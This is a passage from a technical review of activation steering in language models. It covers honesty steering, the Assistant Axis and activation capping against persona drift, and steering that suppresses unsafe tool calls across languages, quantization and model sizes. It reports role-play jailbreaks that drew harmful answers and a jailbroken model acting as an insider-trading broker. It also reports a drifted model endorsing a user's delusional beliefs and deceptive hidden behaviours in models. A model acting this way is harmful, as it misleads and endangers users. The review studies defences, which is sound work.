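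Addition did about as well on MASK, with 77.1% in Llama and 78.8% in Qwen. The gain in honesty there seems to come mainly from the direction, while the choice of rule matters more for the side effects. The direction may also help explain the improvement on AuditBench, where the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool found only 35–39% of the hidden behaviours, fewer than the investigator found without steering. Herbster and colleagues credit both their new training examples and their rules for the improvement, but did not test the two separately on AuditBench.

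The 95% in Among Us is the least convincing of the headline figures. Herbster and colleagues attribute it to honesty because, they say, the target rule does not measurably reduce ability. But in Llama the same rule at the same setting lowered the MMLU score by 16 points and lost about nine in ten AlpacaEval comparisons, so some of the impostors may have lost because they played badly. The mirror rule's 80% is better evidence that honesty itself changed the outcome, since that rule reduced ability much less.

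After the harmful fine-tuning, steering restored honesty on MASK more fully than it restored good behaviour in general. The fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule.

Herbster and colleagues conclude from the recovery in honesty that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. The direction still worked, but it could have rotated somewhat and lost part of its effect. Testing this would require extracting a new direction from the fine-tuned model and comparing the two, which they did not do in any of the four settings. Their results therefore show large gains over the unsteered model but not relative steerability.

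### Why the two studies disagree

Herbster and colleagues found their directions from answers to honest and hostile system prompts, then tested them under similar hostile prompts, using new scenarios with the same type of conflict. Tan and colleagues deliberately found a vector under one instruction and used it under another, so the four new settings are a better test of transfer than the hostile prompts.

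The choice of behaviours probably matters a lot too. Tan and colleagues tested 40, including many that barely responded to steering. Herbster and colleagues tested three, and at least honesty and compassion had clearly separated activations, which suggests that steering is more likely to work on them. Tan and colleagues also found that a behaviour that was easy to steer in one model was usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

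*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found large differences between kinds of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Steering could therefore look much better in a study of general dispositions than in a study of specific identities.

Herbster and colleagues also intervened more heavily. They steered every token, including those in the system prompt, which worked much better than steering only the generated ones. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues added four times the average gap between the two groups in Llama and five times in Qwen, while Tan and colleagues never added more than 1.5 times the gap. Stronger steering might have helped with some of the 40 behaviours, but it would probably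 have made results worse on inputs that respond in reverse.

Model size is a less likely explanation. Tan and colleagues also measured steerability under the original prompt in Llama 3.1 70B, and the behaviours that were easy to steer were largely the same as in the smaller models. Poor choice of layers, which Herbster and colleagues suggest as one reason for weak results in other steering studies, is also unlikely. Tan and colleagues searched all the layers, then repeated the search for the behaviours that had responded worst, and the best layer was almost always the same.

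The studies also differ in that Tan and colleagues reported how steering affected each input, while Herbster and colleagues mostly reported averages. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, addition brought Llama's average honesty score to 75 ± 2.9 over 112 scenarios. If 2.9 is a standard error, as it is in their toxicity results, the standard deviation between answers was about 31 points, compared with about 8 under the honest prompt. Many steered answers must then have scored well below the average, so steering may have remained uneven even where it worked well overall.

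### What scoring by a language model leaves uncertain

A multiple-choice score is exact, but it covers only one token, and a model might choose one answer and then write something different. Scoring whole answers is closer to real use, but the result then depends on the judge. Herbster and colleagues' honesty scores are more trustworthy in this respect than their compassion scores, because the judge knew what mistake the model was supposed to admit and could check whether it did. A judge has no such reference for compassion and might reward sympathetic phrases that a distressed person would find hollow.

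Herbster and colleagues checked the scores in several ways. In one check, the judge compared pairs of answers, which gave much the same ranking of steering strengths. But both methods used the same judge, so any bias towards a certain style could affect both.

They also measured how closely the steered answers resembled answers given under the good prompt, and how much probability the unsteered model assigned to them. Neither measure depends on the judge, and the resemblance was highest at about the same layers as the judge's scores. However, an answer can closely resemble an honest one and still leave out the one fact that matters. None of these checks compares the judge with human readers.

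The coherence score is also a poor measure of whether an answer is useful. Under honesty steering in Llama, the target rule had a coherence score of 87, but the same setting lost about nine in ten comparisons on AlpacaEval. The judge scored the fluency, structure, grammar and relevance of answers to the honesty scenarios, and a model can answer those fluently while doing badly on other tasks. Anyone repeating the test should have people score a random sample of the answers without knowing which were steered, and report the lowest-scoring answers as well as the average.

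## Holding a persona steady through long conversations

The course of a conversation can shift a chatbot out of its usual character even when nobody asks it to change, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how close a model is to its usual helpful persona, and they used activation capping along it to limit drift. Their main test of capping used single-question role-play attacks, and the evidence that it works in long conversations comes from a handful of examples.

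### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each. They asked a model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. These were questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as itself.

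Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of the fully played answers to get a vector for each role. The axis at each layer is then

v = (average for the ordinary Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

scaled to length one. This is an ordinary mean difference, with role-play as the group that lacks the behaviour. A high projection means that the model is close to its usual persona.

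They repeated this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and checked it with principal component analysis of the role vectors. In all three models, the first component (the direction of greatest variation) ran from dramatic or fantastical roles, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the sober end. The component's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer was above 0.71 in every model.

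Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role vector matched the first component, then correlated these values between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second component, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

The models therefore arrange the roles in almost the same way along the first component, which is good evidence that the same procedure finds the same concept in each. This doesn't show that a vector from one model would work in another, because the correlation compares roles, not the axes of the activation space. The first component is also less dependable than the mean difference, which Lu and colleagues recommend for new models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate the Assistant from other roles, and in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, capping along it prevented fewer harmful answers.

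### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had a language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each of four kinds with each chatbot, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The chatbots had no system prompt.

Projections stayed in the Assistant's usual range throughout conversations about coding and, for the most part, writing. They ended much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Llama drifted most in the philosophical conversations, while Gemma also drifted somewhat during writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

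The projection tended to be low after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience feels like, asked for a specific authorial voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Technical questions, editing requests and how-to questions kept it high.

A reply's projection seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. A numerical summary of the user's message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the next reply's projection, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the projection had moved since the last reply. The projection may therefore fall over a therapy-like conversation partly because the user's messages become more emotional. Drift can reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) made Qwen play a broker of insider information. After several ordinary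 requests for explanations, its projection returned to the usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

A low projection is a warning sign but a poor measure of harm. Lu and colleagues used the 275 roles to push the models to different points on the axis, then made harmful requests in the next turn. The correlation between the projection after the first turn and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39–0.52, so the projection explained only 15–27% of the variation. A cap along this axis can't distinguish between the angel and demon roles, which were about equally far from the Assistant, even though the models gave more harmful answers as demons.

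### Calibrating the cap

Lu and colleagues chose the floor and the layers together by testing the four floors described earlier with three widths of layer range at several depths in Qwen and Llama. For each setting, they measured the fall in harmful answers and added up the percentage changes on four capability benchmarks. This search produced the settings already given, with the floor at the 25th percentile of projections and capping applied at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They report no capping results for Gemma.

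That percentile is easy to misread. A lower percentile should mean a lower floor and therefore a looser cap, yet Lu and colleagues describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th when they discuss capping along the first component. This makes sense if they counted percentiles from the Assistant end of the axis, but then their 25th percentile would be the 75th by the usual count. The samples used to calculate the percentile also included answers written to display 240 character traits, not only answers for the 275 roles. Both points are further reasons to set the floor in a new model at the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies.

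A floor at the average for ordinary replies also affects replies that haven't drifted. About half of ordinary replies fall below it if they are spread evenly around the average. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers co-wrote the paper, describes capping as a light-touch method that acts only when activations leave their normal range. That description fits a floor near the bottom of the ordinary range better than one at the average.

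### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 pairs, each combining a role-play jailbreak with a harmful question. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. A language model judged which answers were harmful, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

Many attacks still succeeded with capping. Without it, jailbreaks of this kind produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for similar questions with no role to play. Cutting the first range by 60% would still leave harmful answers to 26–35% of attacks, so capping is at most one layer of defence.

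The capability benchmarks were IFEval (541 instruction-following tests), MMLU Pro (1,400 general knowledge questions), GSM8K (1,000 school mathematics problems) and EQ-Bench (171 emotional intelligence tests). Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

These results are probably a little optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that they report. They had dozens of settings to choose from, so some of the best setting's advantage is likely due to luck. A fair estimate would require testing only the chosen setting on new jailbreaks and new benchmark questions.

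The benchmarks could also miss small losses, because a score of 70% on 1,400 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Scores were 2–3% lower when Lu and colleagues ran the models with vLLM, a faster program, instead of the Transformers library. Capped and uncapped models therefore need to run on the same software, or the effect of changing programs could be mistaken for a side effect of the cap.

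Four benchmarks also cover only a small part of what a chatbot does. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed others, using 67 behaviours in three models. The similarity between two behaviours' directions explained at most 23% of these side effects, so comparing the Assistant Axis with other directions would not reliably show what else capping changes.

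### One long conversation, with and without the cap

For longer conversations, Lu and colleagues rely on case studies. In one, a simulated user talked to Qwen about AI consciousness and came to believe they were developing a new theory of it. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept objecting that something more was happening, and Qwen's projection fell. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen answered that the user was not losing touch with reality. It later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

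Lu and colleagues then replayed the conversation using the same user messages but with the cap on. Qwen stayed measured about consciousness, did not endorse the user's beliefs, and gently encouraged healthier behaviour. The cap also improved the replies in two conversations with users in emotional distress.

A replay can't show how the user would have responded to the capped replies. A real user might have argued harder, changed the subject or left. Lu and colleagues also used the case studies to confirm their choice of settings, so they are not a fully independent test.

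A stronger test would run many new conversations with and without the cap and have people score every turn, because an average over the whole conversation can hide an effect that fades. In one test, *Model vs. User* (2026) steered an assistant towards one value while the user pushed for another. The steering succeeded on average in all three models, but in two of them the effect was strong at first and faded well before the conversation ended. A stronger test would also count repeated sentences, which became more common under steering in the long conversations that Herbster and colleagues tested.

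### When the user wants another persona

Some users want a model to leave its usual persona, for example to play a character in a story or a difficult customer in a training exercise. The cap applies in the same way to these requested changes and to harmful drift. Requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that lowered the projection, so a writer who asks for rougher, more ironic prose might get something blander.

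A capped model can still role-play. Capped Qwen accepted the role of the insider-trading broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. None of the four benchmarks tests how well a model plays a harmless character, so any loss of quality in fiction and role-play is unknown. Anthropic and the website Neuronpedia host a public demo that runs capped and uncapped Llama 3.3 70B side by side, and developers can try their own prompts there.

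Models can also drift from a persona assigned in their instructions back to their default style. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which this happened gradually, in one case within eight rounds of conversation. Capping towards the Assistant would probably make this drift worse. To hold a different persona steady, a deployer would need to find a direction and floor for that persona, which Lu and colleagues did not try.

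They also note that their models were not at the frontier and either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off. None used a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. Their list of roles is probably incomplete, and language models played most of the users. They doubt that a single direction captures everything about the Assistant, since some of its character may be represented nonlinearly or only in the weights. They say it is still an open challenge to use activation capping in production, or to prevent drift during training instead.

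### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns, but coding agents often work for much longer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a real session between a programmer and the coding agent Claude Code, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points they copied the recent context, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session.

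A language model scored the answers from 0, for stating personal preferences outright, to 3, for the usual cautious assistant manner. Ding and colleagues defined drift as the drop in this score compared with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. They tested 23 models from ten organisations, and the scores of 17 dropped by at least 0.30 points.

Of the two models that Lu and colleagues capped, Llama 3.3 70B showed no drift in this session (−0.03). Ding and colleagues tested the other, Qwen 3 32B, separately on 57 sessions, and it drifted in every one, by 0.47 on average. Newer models also vary. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by 0.01.

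Drift usually appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted at the first agent step and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th. Across the 57 sessions, drift declined slightly over time. A short test can therefore catch much of it. Compaction, in which the agent replaces its history with a summary, made almost no difference to drift.

The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average over the 57 sessions was 0.17 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. All 23 models were also reading a session written by Claude, so they may have been imitating the manner of that session. Stating a favourite programming language is harmless in itself, but the four Claude models in the main test also became more likely to break a simple formatting rule.

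A reminder in the prompt restored the model's usual manner. In Claude Sonnet 5, a reminder with a short example raised the score from 1.54 to 2.91, while an unrelated exchange with the same structure raised it to 2.00. The reminder partly dictated the answers, because it told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences. Capping still ought to outperform such a simple alternative, but Lu and colleagues did not compare the two.

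Ding and colleagues tested addition along the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B, but not capping. They added a vector at layer 32, at up to 1.5 times the strength needed to offset the drop in projection after a long session. The projection recovered, but the score for the model's answers did not improve and tended to fall as the projection rose. Capping eight later layers might work better than adding a vector at one middle layer. But a cap keeps the projection above its floor by design, so we can only judge from the replies whether it has kept the persona steady.

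## Other languages, compressed models and tool use

A cap set on English text could interfere with a model's ordinary replies in other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, one of the two models that Lu and colleagues had capped. They used translations of 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions, and computed a mean difference in each language.

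The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averaged 0.743. Noise explains little of these differences, because two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. The similarity was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at only 0.621.

Yoo and colleagues then projected the average ordinary reply in each language onto the English axis, at the layers that Lu and colleagues capped. The average was above the floor for English and below it for all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore shift the average reply in every language except English.

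Steering by addition transferred much better. Yoo and colleagues tested it against role-play jailbreaks in nine languages, and strong steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. The effect was only slightly larger with each language's own axis than with the English one, with a difference of 2.1 percentage points when steering away from the Assistant and 1.8 points when steering mildly towards it.

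### Why the direction transfers and the threshold does not

A new language can shift every projection, just as a new system prompt can. If it does, adding a steering vector still moves each projection by the same amount, but the cap's floor is then at the wrong value.

Suppose ordinary English replies have an average projection of 20, role-play replies average 10, and the floor is 19. In another language the averages are 12 and 6. Adding 3 moves replies towards the Assistant in both languages. But applying the English floor in the second language would raise the average ordinary reply and the average role-play reply to 19, erasing the difference between them. The ordinary reply would rise by 7, more than the original gap of 6 between the two personas. The English floor is a tenth of the gap below the ordinary average, so the equivalent floor in the second language would be 11.4.

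The lower projections may be more than an offset. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's default persona really is closer to role-play in languages with less data, and they found that harmful role-play answers in those languages lay closer to the default. If so, the English cap might make replies safer, but they measured only where the cap would fall, not how it affects answers. Running the cap with the English floor and with a local floor on the same prompts would show whether it does.

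### Language vectors and sentiment

A language vector is the mean difference between a model's activations on the same texts in English and in another language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) tested these vectors on prompts that gave worked examples in English before a question in another language. Adding the vector, usually to the examples alone, raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on school mathematics in 12 languages from 61.0% to 65.9%.

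Accuracy was 63.6% with the vector of the most similar language, 62.4% with random vectors and 62.1% with the vector of the least similar language. The test had only about 84 questions per language, so the small advantage of the most similar language's vector over random vectors could be due to chance. Translating the worked examples did as well as steering (66.1%), but the model had to generate an average of 324 extra tokens per question.

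The vectors also worked across tasks. In Qwen 2.5 7B, vectors from a test of whether one sentence follows from another raised mathematics accuracy from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than vectors from the mathematics test itself did. The best settings changed with the task. In Llama, the highest strength tried worked best for every language on the sentence test, while lower strengths and often an earlier layer worked better on the mathematics tests.

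*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) derived sentiment directions from lists of positive and negative words, which are easier to obtain than labelled sentences. The paper compared an English list with a combined list from 11 languages. An output counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the prompt's language.

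In Gemma 3 4B, the combined list raised success from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa. In Qwen 3 4B, it lowered success in Chinese from 53.4% to 48.0%, perhaps because Chinese dominated that model's training. The combined list included words from every test language, so these gains don't show that it would help in a language it didn't cover.

Success also varied far more between languages than between lists. With the combined list, Gemma succeeded 94.3% of the time in English and 27.2% in Sundanese. Part of the problem was the steering vector's length relative to the activations. Laurent and colleagues report that Gemma's vector had a length of about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for Javanese activations, and that text in such languages broke down at high steering strength. Activation lengths varied less between languages in Qwen 3 32B, where Yoo and colleagues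 found averages from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese. Scaling the steering vector in proportion to activation length in the new language is a simple precaution.

Directions for more language-specific styles can transfer too. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports that directions for figurative language, which includes metaphor, idiom and sarcasm, steered text in languages other than the one they came from.

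### Compressed copies

Many deployed models store their weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. This slightly changes every activation. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed mean-difference vectors separately in full-precision and compressed copies of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The vectors from the compressed copies had a cosine similarity with the full-precision vectors of 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 at 4 bits. For the same effect on sentiment, the compressed copies needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the steering strength used at full precision.

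They also compared how much steering reduced mathematics accuracy when its effect on sentiment was held equal. The reduction was about the same at 8 bits as at full precision, but the estimate at 4 bits was too uncertain to tell. Compression alone could reduce accuracy much more. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits before any steering. Anyone who compared a steered 4-bit model with an unsteered full-precision one would wrongly attribute that loss to steering.

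When Bhandari and Wade steered models towards shorter reasoning, its length fell by at most 12–30% before the models abruptly produced nothing. This happened at roughly the same steering strengths at every numerical precision, so compression made little difference.

That study did not test whether a full-precision vector can be reused, because each copy had its own vector. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) came closer. It used two models with about 2 billion weights and reduced toxicity by pushing different groups of tokens in different directions. Reusing the full-precision set of pushes in a 4-bit copy left no significantly more toxicity than fitting a new set on that copy. The data rule out an increase larger than 14% of the toxicity that ordinary mean-difference steering leaves. Neither study tested a clamp, so a clamp's threshold still needs to be checked in the compressed copy.

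### Steering ordinary tool use

A language model uses a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, by writing a structured call that other software carries out. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that controls whether a model makes a call. They took the difference in mean activations between the prompts on which the model was most likely to start a call and those on which it was least likely to.

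Recomputing the direction worked in all five models tested. In Qwen 3 4B, a direction found with three tools also suppressed calls to six new ones, including email and weather tools. For five of the six, it had a stronger effect than the direction computed for that tool. With search available, steering towards tool calls raised accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question.

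Too much steering produced malformed calls in Qwen and calls to nonexistent tools in two other models. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that suppressing tool calls lowered performance on tasks about time and on tasks that required working out what the user wanted. The right steering strength may also depend on the task. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a tool-call direction still worked on new kinds of task, but those tests set its strength using separate examples from the new tasks.

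### PRISM: suppressing unsafe tool calls

A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still make the harmful tool call. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) therefore judged the calls rather than the text. They counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a valid call that would change something and advance the harmful request, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They tested whether steering against unsafe calls transfers across numerical precision, language and model size.

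The researchers used 35 of the 108 scenarios to find the direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept closely related scenarios, along with all their translations, in the same set. This split avoids the overly optimistic results that come from choosing settings on the test prompts, although the researchers had already seen results on the final scenarios in earlier work.

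#### Labels from a 4-bit copy

Finding a steering direction requires examples of the behaviour, and a well-behaved model produces few unsafe ones. Bonás and colleagues ran each scenario four times on the full-precision model and four times on a 4-bit copy. The number of unsafe responses out of 700 about doubled in the copies of Qwen 3.5 9B (from 28 to 56) and Ministral 3 8B (from 98 to 188), but fell in the copy of Llama 3.1 8B (from 459 to 371).

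They computed the direction, before scaling it to length one, as

d = Σ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄)h

where h is the full-precision model's activation at the end of the prompt, z is the fraction of the four responses that were unsafe, z̄ is the average fraction for that language, and N is its number of prompts. The inner sum runs over prompts and the outer one over languages. If z could only be 0 or 1, each language would contribute a multiple of its mean difference.

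The activations always came from the full-precision model, while the fractions came from either that model or its 4-bit copy. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, and their effects differed by at most 1.8 points. The extra labels helped most when data were scarce. With only eight groups of scenarios, no direction could be computed for Qwen in 12.2% of random subsets using its own labels, compared with 1.1% using the copy's.

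#### Suppression and its cost

Bonás and colleagues added a vector to the activations at every token of one layer and measured its strength relative to the typical spread of projections. They chose the smallest strength that reduced calls nearly as much as the best one on the 17 tuning scenarios, and rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by more than five points.

For the larger models, they first chose a new layer. They then carried the direction over with a linear map, fitted on 1,024 harmless prompts after reducing each model's activations to 256 dimensions, and chose a new strength. The table gives the results on the final test, in which the system prompt did not ask the model to refuse harmful requests:

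| Model | Source of the direction | Unsafe responses, before / after (%) | Change (points) | Change in ordinary tool accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Own labels | 20.6 / 14.6 | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4-bit copy's labels | 20.6 / 15.0 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Own labels | 69.5 / 42.8 | −26.5 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit copy's labels | 69.5 / 44.3 | −25.1 | −2.2 |
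| Ministral 3 14B | Carried from 8B | 18.6 / 10.9 | −7.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Carried from 8B | 48.4 / 13.0 | −35.2 | 0.0 |

The changes include only pairs in which both responses received a valid judgement, so they differ slightly from the simple subtraction. Qwen is missing because neither size proposed any relevant calls on the tuning scenarios, so there was nothing to suppress. As a causal check, the researchers also reversed the direction, and unsafe calls increased in all six models. Across the main interventions, including the reversed ones, accuracy on 914 ordinary tool tasks changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points. Those tasks were all in English, so any damage in the other languages is unknown.

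The carried directions compared well with the larger models' own. In Llama 70B, the model's own direction reduced unsafe responses by 29.9 points, less than the carried one did. In Ministral 14B, the model's own direction reduced them by only 2.8 points, but at a quarter of the carried direction's strength. At equal strength, it reduced them by 10.5 points, compared with 7.7 for the carried direction, and lowered ordinary tool accuracy by 3.4 points. Llama's map predicted activations much less accurately than Ministral's, so a direction can work even when the map fits poorly.

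#### Five languages and Arabic

The directions in the table combine data from Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Bonás and colleagues also found a separate direction for each language and tested it in all five. Ministral's directions worked about equally well in every language. In Llama, a direction reduced unsafe calls by an average of 44.4 points in its own language but only 20.0 points in the others. Hindi was the hardest target: its own direction reduced unsafe calls by 39.6 points, and directions from the other languages reduced them by 5.4 points.

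This is a much larger loss than Yoo and colleagues found for the Assistant Axis, so success with one behaviour doesn't reliably predict success with another. Combining the languages also weakens the effect, since Llama's combined direction reduced unsafe calls by 26.5 points, far less than each language's own direction did.

The combined direction was found, and its settings chosen, without using Arabic. In Arabic, the version that used the 4-bit copy's labels reduced Llama's unsafe responses by 22.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 44.1. The direction probably works in Arabic, but the test had only 11 scenarios, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Ministral made too few unsafe calls in Arabic to measure an effect.

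#### From proposed calls to completed actions

The main test recorded tool calls without running them, so Bonás and colleagues tried the same settings on SODA, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which tools act on a simulated environment and return results. Using the 4-bit copy's labels, steering cut the share of tasks in which Llama 8B carried out a harmful action from 59.5% to 41.5%. Ministral 8B's share barely changed, from 33.3% to 32.8%. The test left out SODA's harmless tasks, so it doesn't show whether steering also reduced the legitimate work Llama completed.

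#### What the controls and judges reveal

Random directions of the same length changed the rate of unsafe responses by at most 1.6 points in the larger models. A stricter control shuffled the labels between groups of scenarios before computing the direction. In Llama 70B, the shuffled direction still reduced unsafe responses by 17.6 points, half as much as the transferred direction did. In Llama 8B, a shuffled direction had almost no effect.

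Another control used labels for whether the model called any tool, harmful or not. In Llama 8B, the resulting direction reduced unsafe responses by 28.1 points, slightly more than the direction for unsafe calls. The two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. PRISM may therefore have found a direction for using tools to act on a request, rather than one for harm itself. Both directions came from harmful requests, so they may still differ from a general tool-use direction. That would be consistent with the small changes on ordinary tasks.

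The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. Bonás and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash for the main results and had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5, judge all 952 candidate calls from Llama 70B. The labels from those two models differed on 58.9% of the calls, and no person checked the labels. Steering reduced the rate of unsafe responses by 38.6 percentage points with Claude as judge and 12.4 with Grok, but the rates before steering also differed (53.6% with Claude and 18.3% with Grok). The relative reduction was about 70% with all three judges, which makes it more trustworthy than either judge's rate.

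### What to recalibrate

The following is a reasonable starting point for each change. The advice on thresholds is partly an inference, because most of these studies tested only addition:

| Change | Direction | Strength | Threshold | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language | Try the old one, and compare it with one found in the new language | Rescale to activation length in that language | Set again from ordinary replies in that language | Whether replies stay in the right language |
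| 8-bit or 4-bit copy | Try the old one first | Search around the old value | Measure projections again in the copy | The copy's abilities without steering |
| New tools or tasks | Try the old one first | Choose again on examples of the new task | Measure projections again with the new tool descriptions in the prompt | Malformed calls and missing legitimate ones |
| Larger model | Carry it with a fitted map, or find it again | Choose again, along with the layer | Set again in the larger model | Shuffled labels as well as random directions |

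If several conditions change together, the final test should combine all the changes. PRISM tested precision, language and size separately, so its results can't show whether a direction would still work if all three changed at once.

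## Checking that the model's other abilities survive

When a steered model loses some of its other abilities, its score alone can't show whether the loss comes from the concept, the size of the disturbance or something unrelated to steering. Each of these checks reveals a different failure:

1. Run the model without steering, on the same software, at the same numerical precision and with the same prompts. Without this baseline, a loss caused by compression can look like a cost of steering.
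2. Steer along a random direction of equal size. If scores fall just as far, the damage comes from disturbing the activations and not from the concept. For a clamp or cap, match the average change in the activations, because the same floor on a random direction may affect far more tokens, or far fewer.
3. Prompt for the same behaviour. Some costs come with the behaviour itself, since a model that answers in one sentence will do worse at long calculations however one makes it brief. This check also shows whether a prompt could do the job more cheaply.
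4. Run capability benchmarks for several unrelated skills, to find lost knowledge or reasoning.
5. Have the model write freely, score the fluency and count repeated phrases. Multiple-choice tests can miss a model that picks the right letter but can't write a coherent paragraph.
6. Run safety tests, including harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and questions that invite bias or flattery. These can reveal changes that capability benchmarks miss.
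7. Repeat the main tests on final data that played no part in choosing the direction, layer, strength, threshold or gate. If 20 settings all had a true accuracy of 80%, and each took a different 1,000-question test, the best would score about 82.4% by luck. Final data exposes that luck.

Whether a steered model appears to keep its other abilities can depend on the benchmark. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness with a mean-difference vector. Accuracy fell from 61.6% to 59.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but from 48.7% to 15.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This may be because a GSM8K answer takes several written steps, and one early mistake can ruin it. At least one benchmark should therefore require long answers.

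### How small a loss a test can detect

"No loss" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. If two independent runs each answer n questions with accuracy p, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The scores must differ by 1.96 standard errors before we can tell them apart at the 95% level. For 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy, that is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.035

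or about 3.5 percentage points. For 541 questions, the size of IFEval, it is about 4.8 points. The finding that activation capping caused no overall loss rests partly on IFEval. Even a true loss of 3.5 points would show up in only about half of all 1,000-question tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss, it would need to be about 5 points.

Comparing results question by question narrows this margin, because most questions have the same result with and without steering. Suppose steering changes the result on 60 of 1,000 questions, 40 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The net loss is 2 points, with a standard error of about √60/1,000, or 0.8 points. The margin is now 1.5 points, so this test detects a loss that comparing two independent runs would probably miss. Random sampling of tokens adds changes unrelated to steering, so it helps to make the model always choose its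 most likely token.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a paired comparison of this kind across 500 concepts. An adapter that shifts activations scored 0.867 for steering, and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, scored 0.914. The interval for the difference was 0.021 to 0.072, narrow enough to show that LoRA was slightly better. The learning rate for each concept was chosen using only the other 499, so no concept influenced its own learning rate.

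It is best to decide on the largest acceptable loss before testing, then check whether the whole interval falls within it. In the example with 60 changed results, the measured loss was 2 points, but the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so it would fail a limit of 3.

Adding up changes across several benchmarks can hide a serious loss, since a gain of 12 points on one cancels a loss of 12 on another. Lu and colleagues added up percentage changes this way when choosing settings for activation capping. Reporting each benchmark separately avoids this problem, with the smaller drawback that four independent tests at the 95% level have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A small, unexpected loss is therefore worth checking on new questions.

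### Better at instructions, worse at reasoning

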